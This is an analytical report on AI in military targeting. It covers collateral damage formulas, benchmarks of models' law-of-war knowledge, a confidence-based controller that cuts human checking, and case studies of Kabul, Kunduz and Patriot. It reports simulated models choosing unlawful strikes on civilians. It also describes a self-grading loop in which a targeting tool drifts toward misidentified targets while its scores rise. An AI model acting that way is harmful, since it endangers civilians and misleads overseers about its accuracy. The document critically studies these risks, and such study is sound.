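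The method has up to five levels. An analyst draws a hazard area around the target, using a radius from tables based on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. In the first three levels, an unprotected person standing outside that area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If the area contains no civilian buildings or gathering places, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, where restrictions on the weapon shrink the area. For example, a delayed fuse can make a bomb explode underground or inside the target, so earth or walls absorb the fragments.

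Analysts forecast casualties only at level 5, which they reach when restrictions cannot clear the hazard area or when the target also has a civilian use. The cold store in the invented case goes to level 5 because half of it holds food for the town market. The formula for each affected building is:

(affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table of typical densities for homes, schools, warehouses and other buildings, by day, by night and during events such as religious holidays. Analysts replace the table's figure if they have better intelligence on a particular building. The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending on the type of building, the weapon, the fuse and the distance.

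Suppose the cold store has 20,000 square feet of floor, half of it inside the hazard area, and the table gives 1.5 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.2 by night. The casualty factor for a building with both military and civilian uses is 1. The forecast is then 10 × 1.5 × 1 = 15 casualties by day and 10 × 0.2 × 1 = 2 by night.

Under the 2015 rules, the analyst compared these figures with a casualty cutoff for the operation. With a cutoff of five, the estimate would be "low" with the restriction "night attack only", and the commander could approve the strike. With a cutoff of one, both figures would be too high, and the Secretary of Defense or the President would decide unless they had delegated the decision.

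The Pentagon dropped these cutoffs in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them effective or useful. Under the 2018 targeting manual, a strike still goes to a higher authority when the forecast exceeds the limits for the theatre, but how commanders now set those limits is not publicly known.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the cutoffs began after a lawyer at Central Command stopped an attack on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001 because nobody could prove that the four people near him were bodyguards. Central Command then agreed on numbers in advance, partly so that commanders could tell lawyers to stand down. In the later war against the Islamic State, Gersten sometimes had to ask the head of Central Command for permission to exceed a cutoff, and says he received it "100 times out of 100". Chris Woods, then the director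 of Airwars, defended cutoffs, saying that they made commanders think about civilians and that lower ones led to fewer deaths. Both accounts could be right, since a low cutoff may discourage officers from proposing a strike even if their superiors would always let them exceed it.

### What the forecast leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the forecast as a precise casualty count. The forecast assumes that weapons work as designed. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition, and people whose presence analysts can't predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. When two buses appeared outside the cold store, the table would still have given a forecast of two casualties.

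These omissions can be large. In March 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon's inquiry, the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer found that the commander who approved the strike had not known civilians were there and would otherwise have refused to approve it.

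It is also unclear how accurate the forecasts are when nothing unusual happens. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official whose team took Iraq's population figures from old censuses in 2003, told Defense Daily that the department had not compared predicted deaths with actual deaths in the more than 20 years he had worked on the subject. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool because many other things influence civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm did differ. The spokesman's point is a good reason not to credit a tool with every life saved, but it doesn't explain why nobody could compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

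The forecast's most serious limitation is its dependence on a correct description of the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If the database lists a school as a naval building, the analyst may use the population density for a naval building, and the resulting estimate will be meaningless even if the calculation is correct.

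This is why a language model can help most with the inputs. The arithmetic is simple enough that students at the Joint Targeting School may do it with a calculator in their practical exam. Finding out who is in the building is much harder. Suppose someone posts on a local message board that market workers have slept in the eastern half of the cold store since their homes lost power. A model that finds this post can show the analyst that the night figure of 0.2 is probably too low. If the density at night is the same as by day, the forecast rises from 2 to 15.

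### Why a correct forecast leaves the decision open

Suppose the forecast is exactly right, and a night strike on the cold store will kill two civilians and delay drone assembly by ten days. The delay may prevent no attacks if the enemy has a month's supply of finished drones, or save many lives if it has none and a relief convoy reaches the port next week, yet the forecast is two deaths in both situations.

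More intelligence could show how many drones the enemy has, but it might not settle the decision. Analysts might conclude that the delay would prevent four attacks, one of which would probably hit something. Two competent commanders with the same facts and forecast could still disagree about whether to approve the strike.

Military advantage and civilian harm are hard to weigh against each other because they have no common unit. A staff could create one by requiring at least five days' delay for each civilian death. Any program could then confirm that the strike is exactly at the limit. But the person who chose five days would have made the judgment, probably without knowing anything about this convoy or these workers. Israeli officers have described fixed allowances of this kind in Gaza. The five-day rule would also ignore injuries and the loss of the market's food, both of which the law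 counts as civilian harm.

The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Under the standard described in Lawfare, US commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The duty to take precautions also means that a commander cannot simply rely on a low forecast of civilian harm. Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike points out that an officer who believed the school was an empty military building could have found the attack proportionate on paper. The analysis therefore asks whether adequate precautions were taken in estimating the harm.

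Numbers are more decisive when the staff compares ways of attacking the same target. If a night strike is as likely to destroy the depot as a day strike but would kill two people instead of 15, the staff can choose it without weighing lives against military advantage. Software can and should find such options. The staff must make that judgment again if the safer option is less likely to work, for example if a smaller bomb would kill one fewer person but has a 70% chance of destroying the depot instead of 90%.

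### What tests of models' legal knowledge measure

Language models do well on multiple-choice questions about the law of armed conflict. *ARMOR 2025* tested 21 models on 519 questions about US law-of-war guidance, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, while guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Most of these models are now well behind the best, so newer models may score higher.

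A high score proves little, as one sample question shows. The question describes a target whose destruction would bring a "significant" military advantage and probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, because the answer only restates the rule. The two wrong options are also extreme, since one forbids any attack that kills civilians and the other permits the attack without restriction. Another sample question is about a senior officer's financial disclosure, which has nothing to do with targeting.

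Models make more mistakes when they have to apply the rules themselves. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked for battle plans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92% of the situations where a legal limit applied. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in only 31% to 39%. Of all violations, 38% involved disproportionate force and 27% involved attacks on protected sites. Models that failed to mention a legal limit also tended to break it, so many of the errors probably occurred because the model failed to notice the limit. Letting five of the models reason before answering raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

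A weakness of the scores is that the three language models that graded the plans were also among those tested. The graders had checklists written by military law experts. To find out how much the checklists helped, Li and colleagues had five models judge 27 scenarios with and without them, and compared the results with experts' judgments. The published rates imply that the experts found 14 plans unlawful and 13 lawful, which makes it possible to calculate how many violations the models missed.

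| Average of five models | Without a checklist | With the experts' checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the experts | 71% | 89% |
| Called a lawful plan unlawful | 20% | 6% |
| Missed an unlawful plan | 37% | 16% |

If these rates held for 1,000 plans of which 100 were unlawful, models without a checklist would miss about 37 unlawful plans and wrongly object to about 180 lawful ones. With the checklist, they would miss about 16 and wrongly object to about 56. The sample is small and the models date from early 2026, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the improvement. The experts had already done much of the weighing of harm against advantage when they turned proportionality into specific questions based on earlier cases, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had learned to do that weighing themselves.

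A model's willingness to refuse illegal requests is weak evidence that it can review a strike. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests designed to elicit violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. But a request to strike the naval building in Minab would not have looked illegal, and a reviewer would have needed to discover that the building was a school.

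In longer simulations, models have also chosen unlawful attacks without being asked to. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models directed the countries' actions. All three models tested struck civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average simulated civilian toll rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones. These are old models acting as decision-makers, so the results don't show how a current model would review someone else's plan. They do suggest testing a legal assistant over a whole simulated campaign, because a model may become less careful about later strikes.

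There is less evidence on whether a model gives the same legal answer when someone rewords the question. Neither *ARMOR 2025* nor *WARBENCH* tested this directly, but Li and colleagues found that the three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, although the violence was similar. An office could test for consistency by describing the cold store in ten ways, some beginning with the drone parts and others with the market's food. The lawyer should not rely on the model's legal conclusion if it changes between descriptions.

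The evidence on invented law is also limited. *ARMOR 2025* reports that some models made up rules, but not how often. A simple program could catch many of these by looking up each cited paragraph and comparing the quotation with the original. A lawyer would still have to read the cited paragraphs, because the program would not detect when a real one fails to support the argument.

### Leaving the law to lawyers, or giving them faster tools

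The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict worldwide, accepts that software can help people apply the law, but wants people to make the legal judgments because the law's duties fall on them. Just Security's analysis similarly holds that armed forces cannot delegate legal responsibility for verifying targets to an algorithm, and that a targeting officer, lawyer or commander must remain accountable when approving a strike.

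Military lawyers who welcome these tools expect faster checks to lead to better precautions. They argue that a good tool raises the legal standard its owner must meet, because it makes more precautions feasible. A lawyer who needs a day to search local news, property records and old intelligence notes may not have time to do so before a strike, but if a model can do it in ten minutes, it becomes hard to argue that the search was not feasible.

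This is a strong argument for using models to look for facts, and it is consistent with the Red Cross's position. It does not support letting a model decide whether the harm is excessive, because making that decision faster does not protect anyone. The argument also depends on staff spending the time they save on more checks.

Military lawyers have published little about using language models to review strikes, so it is hard to know whether they do. The press reports about automated legal reasoning in the Iran war also do not show how much of the lawyers' work the software replaced.

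### What a legal adviser can hand over

A model can safely retrieve rules if it links each one to the original text. The lawyer has to tell it which rules apply, because a general model may cite the Geneva Conventions correctly but not know about a classified rule of engagement, a US reservation to NATO doctrine, or a recent order that forbids strikes near a port.

A model is probably most useful for listing missing facts. For the cold store, it could generate questions about who sleeps there, when someone last photographed the eastern half, whether the traders could move the food, and how many finished drones the enemy already has. Such questions may stop an unlawful strike, and the lawyer loses only a minute on each unnecessary one. But the lawyer may stop looking for questions that aren't on the model's list. One remedy, suggested by the experts' checklists in *WARBENCH*, is for lawyers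 to write the standard questions for each type of target and for the model to add to them.

Drafting the legal memo is riskier because a model can write a persuasive case for either side. The model can reasonably draft the section on facts, with a dated source for each fact. The lawyer should write the section on proportionality and state what would change the conclusion, for example "unlawful if more than a few people sleep in the eastern half". If two buses then arrive at the site, the commander can check whether that condition now applies. If the lawyer wants the model's help with the argument, asking for the best case against the strike is more useful than asking for a balanced memo, because other staff have already made the case for it.

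A model should not decide whether a strike is lawful. The tests show that models without a checklist miss many violations, and even a model that missed none could not settle a close question of proportionality, because no measurement would settle it. The history of casualty cutoffs also suggests that a commander in a hurry could use the word "lawful" on a screen to end an argument with a lawyer, as commanders once used a cutoff. A lawyer should look again at any strike the model flags, but should not shorten the review when the model finds no problem.

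### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The United States cut the staff who do this work shortly before the Iran war. The Pentagon had set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 and placed specialists at its regional commands to advise on civilians near targets. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the new administration asked officials on its first day for plans to close the centre, although Congress had to approve any formal closure.

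Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the number of people working on civilian harm from 200 to fewer than 40, according to Politico. The head of Central Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had both urged him not to. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and Central Command's team from ten to one. A letter from Democratic senators, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), puts the regional commands' cut at more than 90%.

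These figures are consistent. If the original 200 included the centre's 40, the other offices had about 160 people. A 90% cut to those offices would leave 16, or 25 with the nine at the centre.

The Pentagon review that Bloomberg described listed the cuts among the causes of the strike on the school. It is uncertain whether a full staff would have prevented it. The database entry was already wrong in 2023 and 2024, when the centre was growing, and nobody there corrected it. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. But more people would have been available to check targets in the weeks before the war.

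During the same period, the centre developed an AI assistant that helps military staff analyse information about civilians near a planned operation. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time to produce an assessment by 97%. A defence official said a related tool, built with the Maven Smart System, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". That may be true, but the 97% measures only speed, and The Intercept does not report how many schools, clinics or sleeping workers the assistant found or missed.

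Whether such a tool helps reviewers or replaces them depends on how many people remain to check its work. Suppose an assessment takes one person eight hours by hand, so ten people finish ten in an eight-hour day. If the assistant cuts this to about 14 minutes, one person can produce 33 a day without checking any of them. If a proper check adds an hour to each, that person can finish only six, fewer than the original team did by hand. Ten people could finish more than 60 with the same checks.

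## The final approval and strikes decided in minutes

Two people could claim to give the final approval for a planned strike. The commander who signs the target list a day or more ahead can ask for the full file on any target, but may see only one line about it. The officer or pilot who agrees to release the weapon has a live picture and a radio, but little of the file. They can still stop the strike if the target has moved, if civilians have arrived, or if nobody can confirm that the crew is looking at the right building.

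When a target appears at short notice, the two approvals may come minutes apart. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff write in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that this would happen more often in a large war. Staffs plan deliberate strikes 24 to 96 hours ahead, and many of an advanced enemy's vehicles will have moved before the strike. The people running current operations would then take over those targets.

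### Letting confidence decide how much people check

In a paper for the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose that software should determine how closely people check each target. Their controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100: the AI's confidence in its detection and the risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. When both are high, AI does every step except the last, in which an officer validates the target and authorises the strike. When both are low, a person verifies each step.

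In between, the controller blends its rules. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate". This gives four equally weighted combinations, each with a human involvement score of 0 (minimum), 0.5 (moderate) or 1 (maximum). If the four scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.5, which means moderate involvement. At that level, a person steps in only if the AI's confidence or its estimate of the risk to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict threshold.

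The idea has some appeal, because a tank in open desert needs less checking than a walled compound in a city. But nobody had tested the design when the paper appeared, and it depends heavily on the confidence score. The experimental Air Force system that was right about 25% of the time reported 90% confidence, which this controller would probably treat as a reason for less checking. Even when an image classifier correctly reports high confidence that it has detected a large building, it may have no information about whether the building is a hospital. A language model's stated confidence is an even weaker basis for deciding how much to check, because the model produces it in the same way as the rest of its text.

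Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a later version of the controller could learn from whether people had to correct its past decisions. An error that nobody noticed would then count as a success, so the controller would learn to reduce checking where reviewers miss the most errors.

### Is it enough to keep the last step?

The controller relies on a common argument, which also underlies Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always decide what to shoot:

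1. Until someone releases a weapon, a targeting mistake has hurt nobody.
2. The person who approves the release can notice earlier mistakes.
3. That person has the time and power to refuse.
4. AI can therefore speed up every earlier step without taking the decision to kill away from people.

The claim about harm is true when the software identifies a wrong target, but not when it misses a real one. If it overlooks a missile launcher, the final approver never hears about the launcher, which may then fire. Lowrance and colleagues accept that only analysts who spot-check the raw images can find such misses.

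The approver can notice an earlier mistake only if the material they receive shows some sign of it. If a summary has dropped the word "probably", or a search has missed the trader's website, the case will still look complete to the approver.

Time would also be short in a large war, where Lowrance and colleagues expect thousands of targets a day. They recommend giving several officers the power to approve, with busy offices passing targets to quieter ones. Officers would then have more time for each target, but an officer in a quieter office may know less about the town.

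Earlier checks also matter because they reduce the number of errors that reach the final reviewer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and four successive checks each catch half of the errors that reach them. About one wrong target gets through. If AI replaces the first three checks and 20 wrong targets still reach the last reviewer, ten get through. To bring that back down to about one, the last reviewer, who usually has the least time of the four, would have to catch 94% of the errors instead of 50%.

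Jesse Crifasi's article for the Modern War Institute also makes commanders the final arbiters. Crifasi would let AI support people, but not replace them, in checking the rules of engagement, assessing proportionality and finding military necessity, and wants doctrine to specify the points where a person must step in. This is better than reserving only the last step for people, because some of these judgments come earlier. However, all three depend on a correct description of the target, so the list should also include confirming what the target is. Crifasi also calls time the most compelling measure of AI's value in targeting, and by that measure every one of these human checks looks like a drawback.

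Defenders of a fast final step can reply that approval need not rest on one person. A linguist can approve the translation, an analyst the assessment of the building's use, and a lawyer the legal reasoning, each with enough time to examine it. The last approver then only has to confirm that the approvals are complete and that nothing has changed. This is the best answer to the objection and a sensible way to organise deliberate targeting, but it works only if the approvers have different evidence and know what the others have checked. In three well-documented mistakes, several people took part in the decision and still did not prevent the error.

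### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. Three days later, a US drone strike meant to prevent another attack killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In its account of the day, U.S. Central Command (2021) said that staff had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the previous 36 hours, many of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at a compound that staff linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. They followed the car for eight hours while the driver picked up passengers, visited offices, carried bags and jugs, and dropped the passengers off. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and at 4:53 a missile hit it. The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker (Roque, *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike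 procedure changes*).

General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said that the strike was not rushed but that there had been no time to study the target's pattern of life. These statements can both be true, because the team had watched the car all day but had two minutes to look at the courtyard.

The long watch did not correct the mistake because the team interpreted what it saw in light of its original suspicion. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, called this confirmation bias, according to CBS News. A small bias of this kind adds up over repeated observations. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the car belongs to a bomber, then sees six things that an aid worker would do just as often as a bomber. Its estimate should stay at 10%, but if it treats each action as 1.5 times as likely to come from a bomber, the estimate rises to 56%.

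At 9:35 a.m. the car stopped at a compound that contained the office of an aid group, Nutrition and Education International. Central Command learned this only later, although the team had more than seven hours to find out who worked there. A language model with access to maps and lists of aid organisations might have found the office in minutes. It might also have flagged, from the timeline alone, that the car's movements resembled an ordinary working day, with passengers picked up around nine and dropped off after four.

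The same model could have made the mistake worse. At about the time the men unloaded the car, a report arrived that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies. A model asked to summarise the evidence could easily have combined the unloading and the report into one coherent account of a bomb plot.

Neither use would have revealed who was in the courtyard. The team reported two adult men, but the video showed evidence of a child two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The only way to see the child in time was to look at the video, though Said acknowledged having weeks to study material that the team had to absorb in hours.

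Interviews listed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) indicate that at least 22 people were directly involved. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said blamed "an aggregate process breakdown". He also called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing wider conclusions from it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that the strike is a reason to question the drone programme's basic methods. The time pressure was unusual, but people had explained away contrary evidence before, in Kunduz.

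### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired 211 rounds at a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The crew had watched the building for 68 minutes, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). The investigators counted 30 dead. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that the charity later raised its count to 42. The intended target was a government compound about 400 metres away that Afghan forces planned to clear of insurgents.

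The aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early for another emergency, without the no-strike locations, and its data link failed on the way. After evading a suspected missile, it circled so far from the city that its sensors placed the correct coordinates in an empty field. The crew picked out the nearest large compound and asked the controller on the ground whether it was the target. Neither the controller nor the ground commander could see the compound, but the controller said yes about 15 seconds later, after the commander had asked the Afghan forces.

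When the aircraft moved closer, the same coordinates led to the right building. One crew member wanted to be certain before anyone declared people hostile, so the crew asked for a description. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The crew trusted this description over the coordinates, but it was the hospital that had a covered gate to the north, and the real target's only vehicle gate was to the south.

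The ground commander ordered the strike believing that enemy fire had pinned down the Afghan convoy near its objective. But the convoy was about nine kilometres away and not under fire, and one of the gunship's sensors had been following it.

A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The staff there had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015). Ordinary software, without a language model, could have found the match almost instantly if given the right coordinates. A search at the intended target could have found no match, and the crew might have taken that as permission to fire on the hospital. A search where the guns were aimed, or within 500 metres of the intended target, would have found the hospital.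 Because the data link was down, the crew would also have needed a copy of the list on board.

A language model could have followed the radio traffic and kept a short list of contradictions: the coordinates and the building did not match, nobody had seen hostile acts, and the convoy was not where the commander thought it was. But part of the radio traffic was hard to hear, so the model might have worked from a faulty transcript.

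When the controller asked the crew to "soften the target", they had to ask what this meant. Crifasi warns that general language models lack the military meaning of even "destroy", which includes keeping a target out of action for the rest of the mission. A model that flagged "soften" as ambiguous would have supported the crew's question, but one that rewrote it as "engage the target" might have prevented them from asking.

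### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study (Hawley, 2007), reports that the Tornado had been misclassified as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. US crews fired on 11 objects in all, and the other nine were enemy missiles.

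Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in that period, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. The two fatal errors amount to only about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of the US engagements because enemy missiles were so rare. The per-flight rate is rough, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

Tests had shown for years that the software could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training never covered this. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. Having more approvers did not save the Navy jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all misidentified it. If all three relied on similar data, their agreement was only weak evidence that the identification was correct.

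A language model would have been little use at the moment of firing, because a crew that may have only seconds to decide has no time to read a paragraph. A fluent explanation of why the object was a missile might have strengthened their trust in that identification. The model could have helped months earlier by comparing the test reports with the training manuals and listing every known fault that the manuals left out.

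*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing afterwards recommended operating the system manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted more human control, but noted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design. The right amount of checking changes with the situation, which is a good argument for something like the War College's dial. But the setting should depend on the number of friendly or civilian objects nearby as well as on the machine's confidence. With thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, even a very accurate classifier needs close checking.

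### A model that argues against the strike

After the Kabul strike, Said recommended a "red team", someone in the room who would question the others' conclusions and point out that the activity on the screen "could also be very benign", according to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*.

A language model has some advantages in this role. It doesn't get tired, whereas the American troops in Kunduz had been fighting for almost five days. It has no superior to please, and the staff can give it their observations without their interpretation. But it can produce an objection to any strike, and if it objects equally strongly to good and bad ones, its objections don't help approvers tell them apart. Approvers would soon learn to dismiss them, much as commanders bypassed the database warnings before Minab.

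The model would be more useful if it gave one rival explanation and one fact that could settle the matter. In Kabul, it might have written, "This may be an aid worker on a normal round. Who occupies the office visited at 9:35?" A red team member would then decide whether to press the question, because a person can telephone someone, insist on an answer and ask the commander to wait. Before using such a tool, a force could test it on past cases, including justified strikes, to see whether its objections are stronger for the mistaken strikes.

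Waiting can also be dangerous. The Kabul team feared that the car could reach the airport within moments, and fired while it was parked partly to reduce the risk to civilians. The team had plenty of time to investigate another explanation at ten in the morning, but little by 4:51 p.m. Even for a strike decided in minutes, the model should start looking for objections when the surveillance begins.

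### What to show the approver

Reading 200 words takes about 50 seconds, or 42% of the two minutes between the car's arrival in the courtyard and the strike. The approver is not watching the target while reading, so any text on the screen has to be worth that time.

| Aid | What the approver does with it | Effect in the last minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Protected places around the aim point | Looks at a map | Helps, if the list is current and works offline |
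| Changes since the last approval | Reads a line and checks the picture | Helps |
| Unresolved contradictions | Asks a question by radio | Helps, if there are only one or two |
| Rival explanation with a fact to check | Sends someone to check it | Helps, if the search began earlier |
| Summary of the case for striking | Reads it instead of watching | Displaces looking |
| Confidence score | Compares it with a threshold | Displaces looking |
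| Drafted justification | Signs it | Displaces looking and thinking |

A second person can read the model's output and speak up only when something needs an answer, so the approver can keep watching the picture. If nobody can confirm the aim point in time, the default should be to hold fire.

Forces will want an exception for self-defence, and sometimes they will need one. But in all three cases, people fired because they believed that they or others were in immediate danger, so the claim of danger needs its own check. In Kunduz, this would have meant asking the gunship crew where the convoy was.

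## Assessing the strike afterwards and investigating errors

After a strike, the staff must find out what it did, partly to decide whether to strike again. US forces call this battle damage assessment and do it in three stages. As Cohen explains, the first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

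At the cold store, the collapsed roof shows only that the bomb hit. Finding out whether the depot still works takes a few more nights of watching for lorries, and if they keep coming, the staff may recommend a second strike. It is harder to tell whether drone assembly has slowed, because the evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from the number of drones the enemy launches next month. The same difficulty affects whole campaigns. Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that US forces had mostly run out of listed targets in Iran, yet O'Connor found that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November.

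None of these questions covers whether anyone was sleeping in the eastern half. Staff usually examine civilian harm separately, often only after someone has reported it.

### Why civilian deaths go uncounted

Commanders need the damage results before they can plan the next mission. Much of the evidence is visible from the air, but deaths inside buildings are not. Evidence of those deaths is in hospitals, cemeteries and relatives' messages, and commanders can plan the next mission without it.

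A strike can therefore look successful in a damage assessment and still be a disaster. The missiles in Minab destroyed a building that the staff had meant to hit, so an assessment that compared the damage only with the target file would count the strike as a success.

Military and independent counts often differ, as they did in Kunduz (30 dead against 42). In February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria and reportedly killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon publicly accepted one death, that of a 20-year-old student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in a review released about a year and a half later, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The gap may be smaller than it looks because three was the highest estimate, but other reports said that up to five medical workers from an Iranian-backed force had also died.

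An official count of strikes that killed civilians can be far too low without anyone lying. Suppose 40 of 1,000 strikes kill civilians, the military receives reports about 20 of them, and staff find enough evidence to accept 10. The official record then shows civilian deaths in 1% of strikes instead of 4%.

War also restricts the reporting that such reviews depend on. Iran shut down the internet on the first day, kept most foreign journalists out, and reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media, according to AP. The government publicised the deaths in Minab heavily, but a strike that killed one family in a village might have gone unreported abroad.

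A force could estimate what it misses by investigating a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about. If it examined 300 of the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days and found no civilian deaths, the share of strikes that killed civilians would probably be below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 130 strikes.

### What language models could do for investigators

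An investigator has to match each allegation to a strike. A relative might write that a missile hit the school in Minab at a quarter to eleven on 9 Esfand, a date in the Iranian calendar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the time as about 10:45 a.m. A military log in Greenwich time would list the same strike as 07:15 on 28 February, with coordinates instead of a place name. A language model can find the date, time and place in the Persian message, ordinary software can convert them to the log's format, and a person can compare the result with the log.

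When a model matches allegations to US strikes, a missed match is more serious than a wrong one, because it may end a family's case rather than waste an investigator's afternoon. Suppose an office receives 200 allegations, 120 of them concern real US strikes, and the model matches 108 of those correctly. If the office closes every unmatched case, it dismisses 12 families whose allegations concerned real strikes. A model can reasonably open cases and put them in order, but a person should read the original message before closing one.

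Models could also read local news, hospital lists and memorial posts in languages the investigators don't know. Death counts change quickly after a strike. In Minab, doctors estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the day and warned that this was probably too low. State media reported about 150 the next day and later 168. A poor summary could present these as three conflicting claims, although they are mostly successive counts of the same dead. Airwars' researchers spent months establishing the victims' names. A model could speed that up by suggesting which differently spelled names belong to the same child, but mistakenly merging two cousins would remove one of them from the list.

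A model can usefully draft a timeline if every entry cites its source and the draft leaves disagreements unresolved. An inquiry into Minab, for example, would need to keep the conflicting accounts of the warnings separate, and a model writing a smooth narrative would be more likely to choose one of them.

Language models may be most valuable for finding causes of error that recur across inquiries, because nobody has time to reread hundreds of old ones. A model could sort the inquiries by whether the database was out of date, people arrived late or somebody ignored a doubt, and an investigator could check the sorting against the originals. It cannot find causes that nobody recorded. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says they have not examined the technology used to select the target. A search of those files would therefore find almost no mistakes caused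 by AI, even if such mistakes were common.

There is little public evidence that armed forces use language models for any of this. The software Klare describes reviews damage reports, which is the part of assessment that armed forces already do. Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty researcher, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whoever made the decision. That view underrates the value of catching a mistake before anyone dies, but without checks afterwards a force cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

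### When a system grades its own targets

If the software that proposed a target also assesses the result, it may repeat its original mistake. Suppose a force strikes 100 buildings, ten of them civilian buildings mislabeled as military, and destroys 90% of each kind. Software that compares pictures of the ruins with the target files will report 90 successes, although only 81 of those buildings were military.

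The errors grow when these grades influence the next list. The invented figures below compare warehouses, which staff usually identify correctly, with walled compounds, which are easier to destroy but harder to identify.

| | Warehouses | Compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed when struck | 90% | 98% |
| Correctly identified as military | 95% | 70% |
| Grade from pictures of the damage | 90% | 98% |
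| Military and destroyed | 85.5% | 68.6% |

A system tuned to raise its grade would propose more compounds. If compounds rose from half of the list to 80%, the average grade would rise from 94% to about 96%, and the tool would appear to the staff to be improving. However, the share of struck buildings that were not military would also rise, from 17.5% to 25%.

This can happen without retraining a model. An engineer might add last week's "successful" target files to the prompt as examples, or an officer might ask for more targets like the ones that went well. It is not publicly known how far grades from the Iran war have shaped later target lists.

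Investigators should recheck the target's identity in a sample of strikes, using evidence that was not used to nominate the target, such as new intercepts, reports from the ground or hospital records. Until they have checked a strike, its file should say "building destroyed, identity not rechecked", and engineers should not use the strike as an example of a good target.

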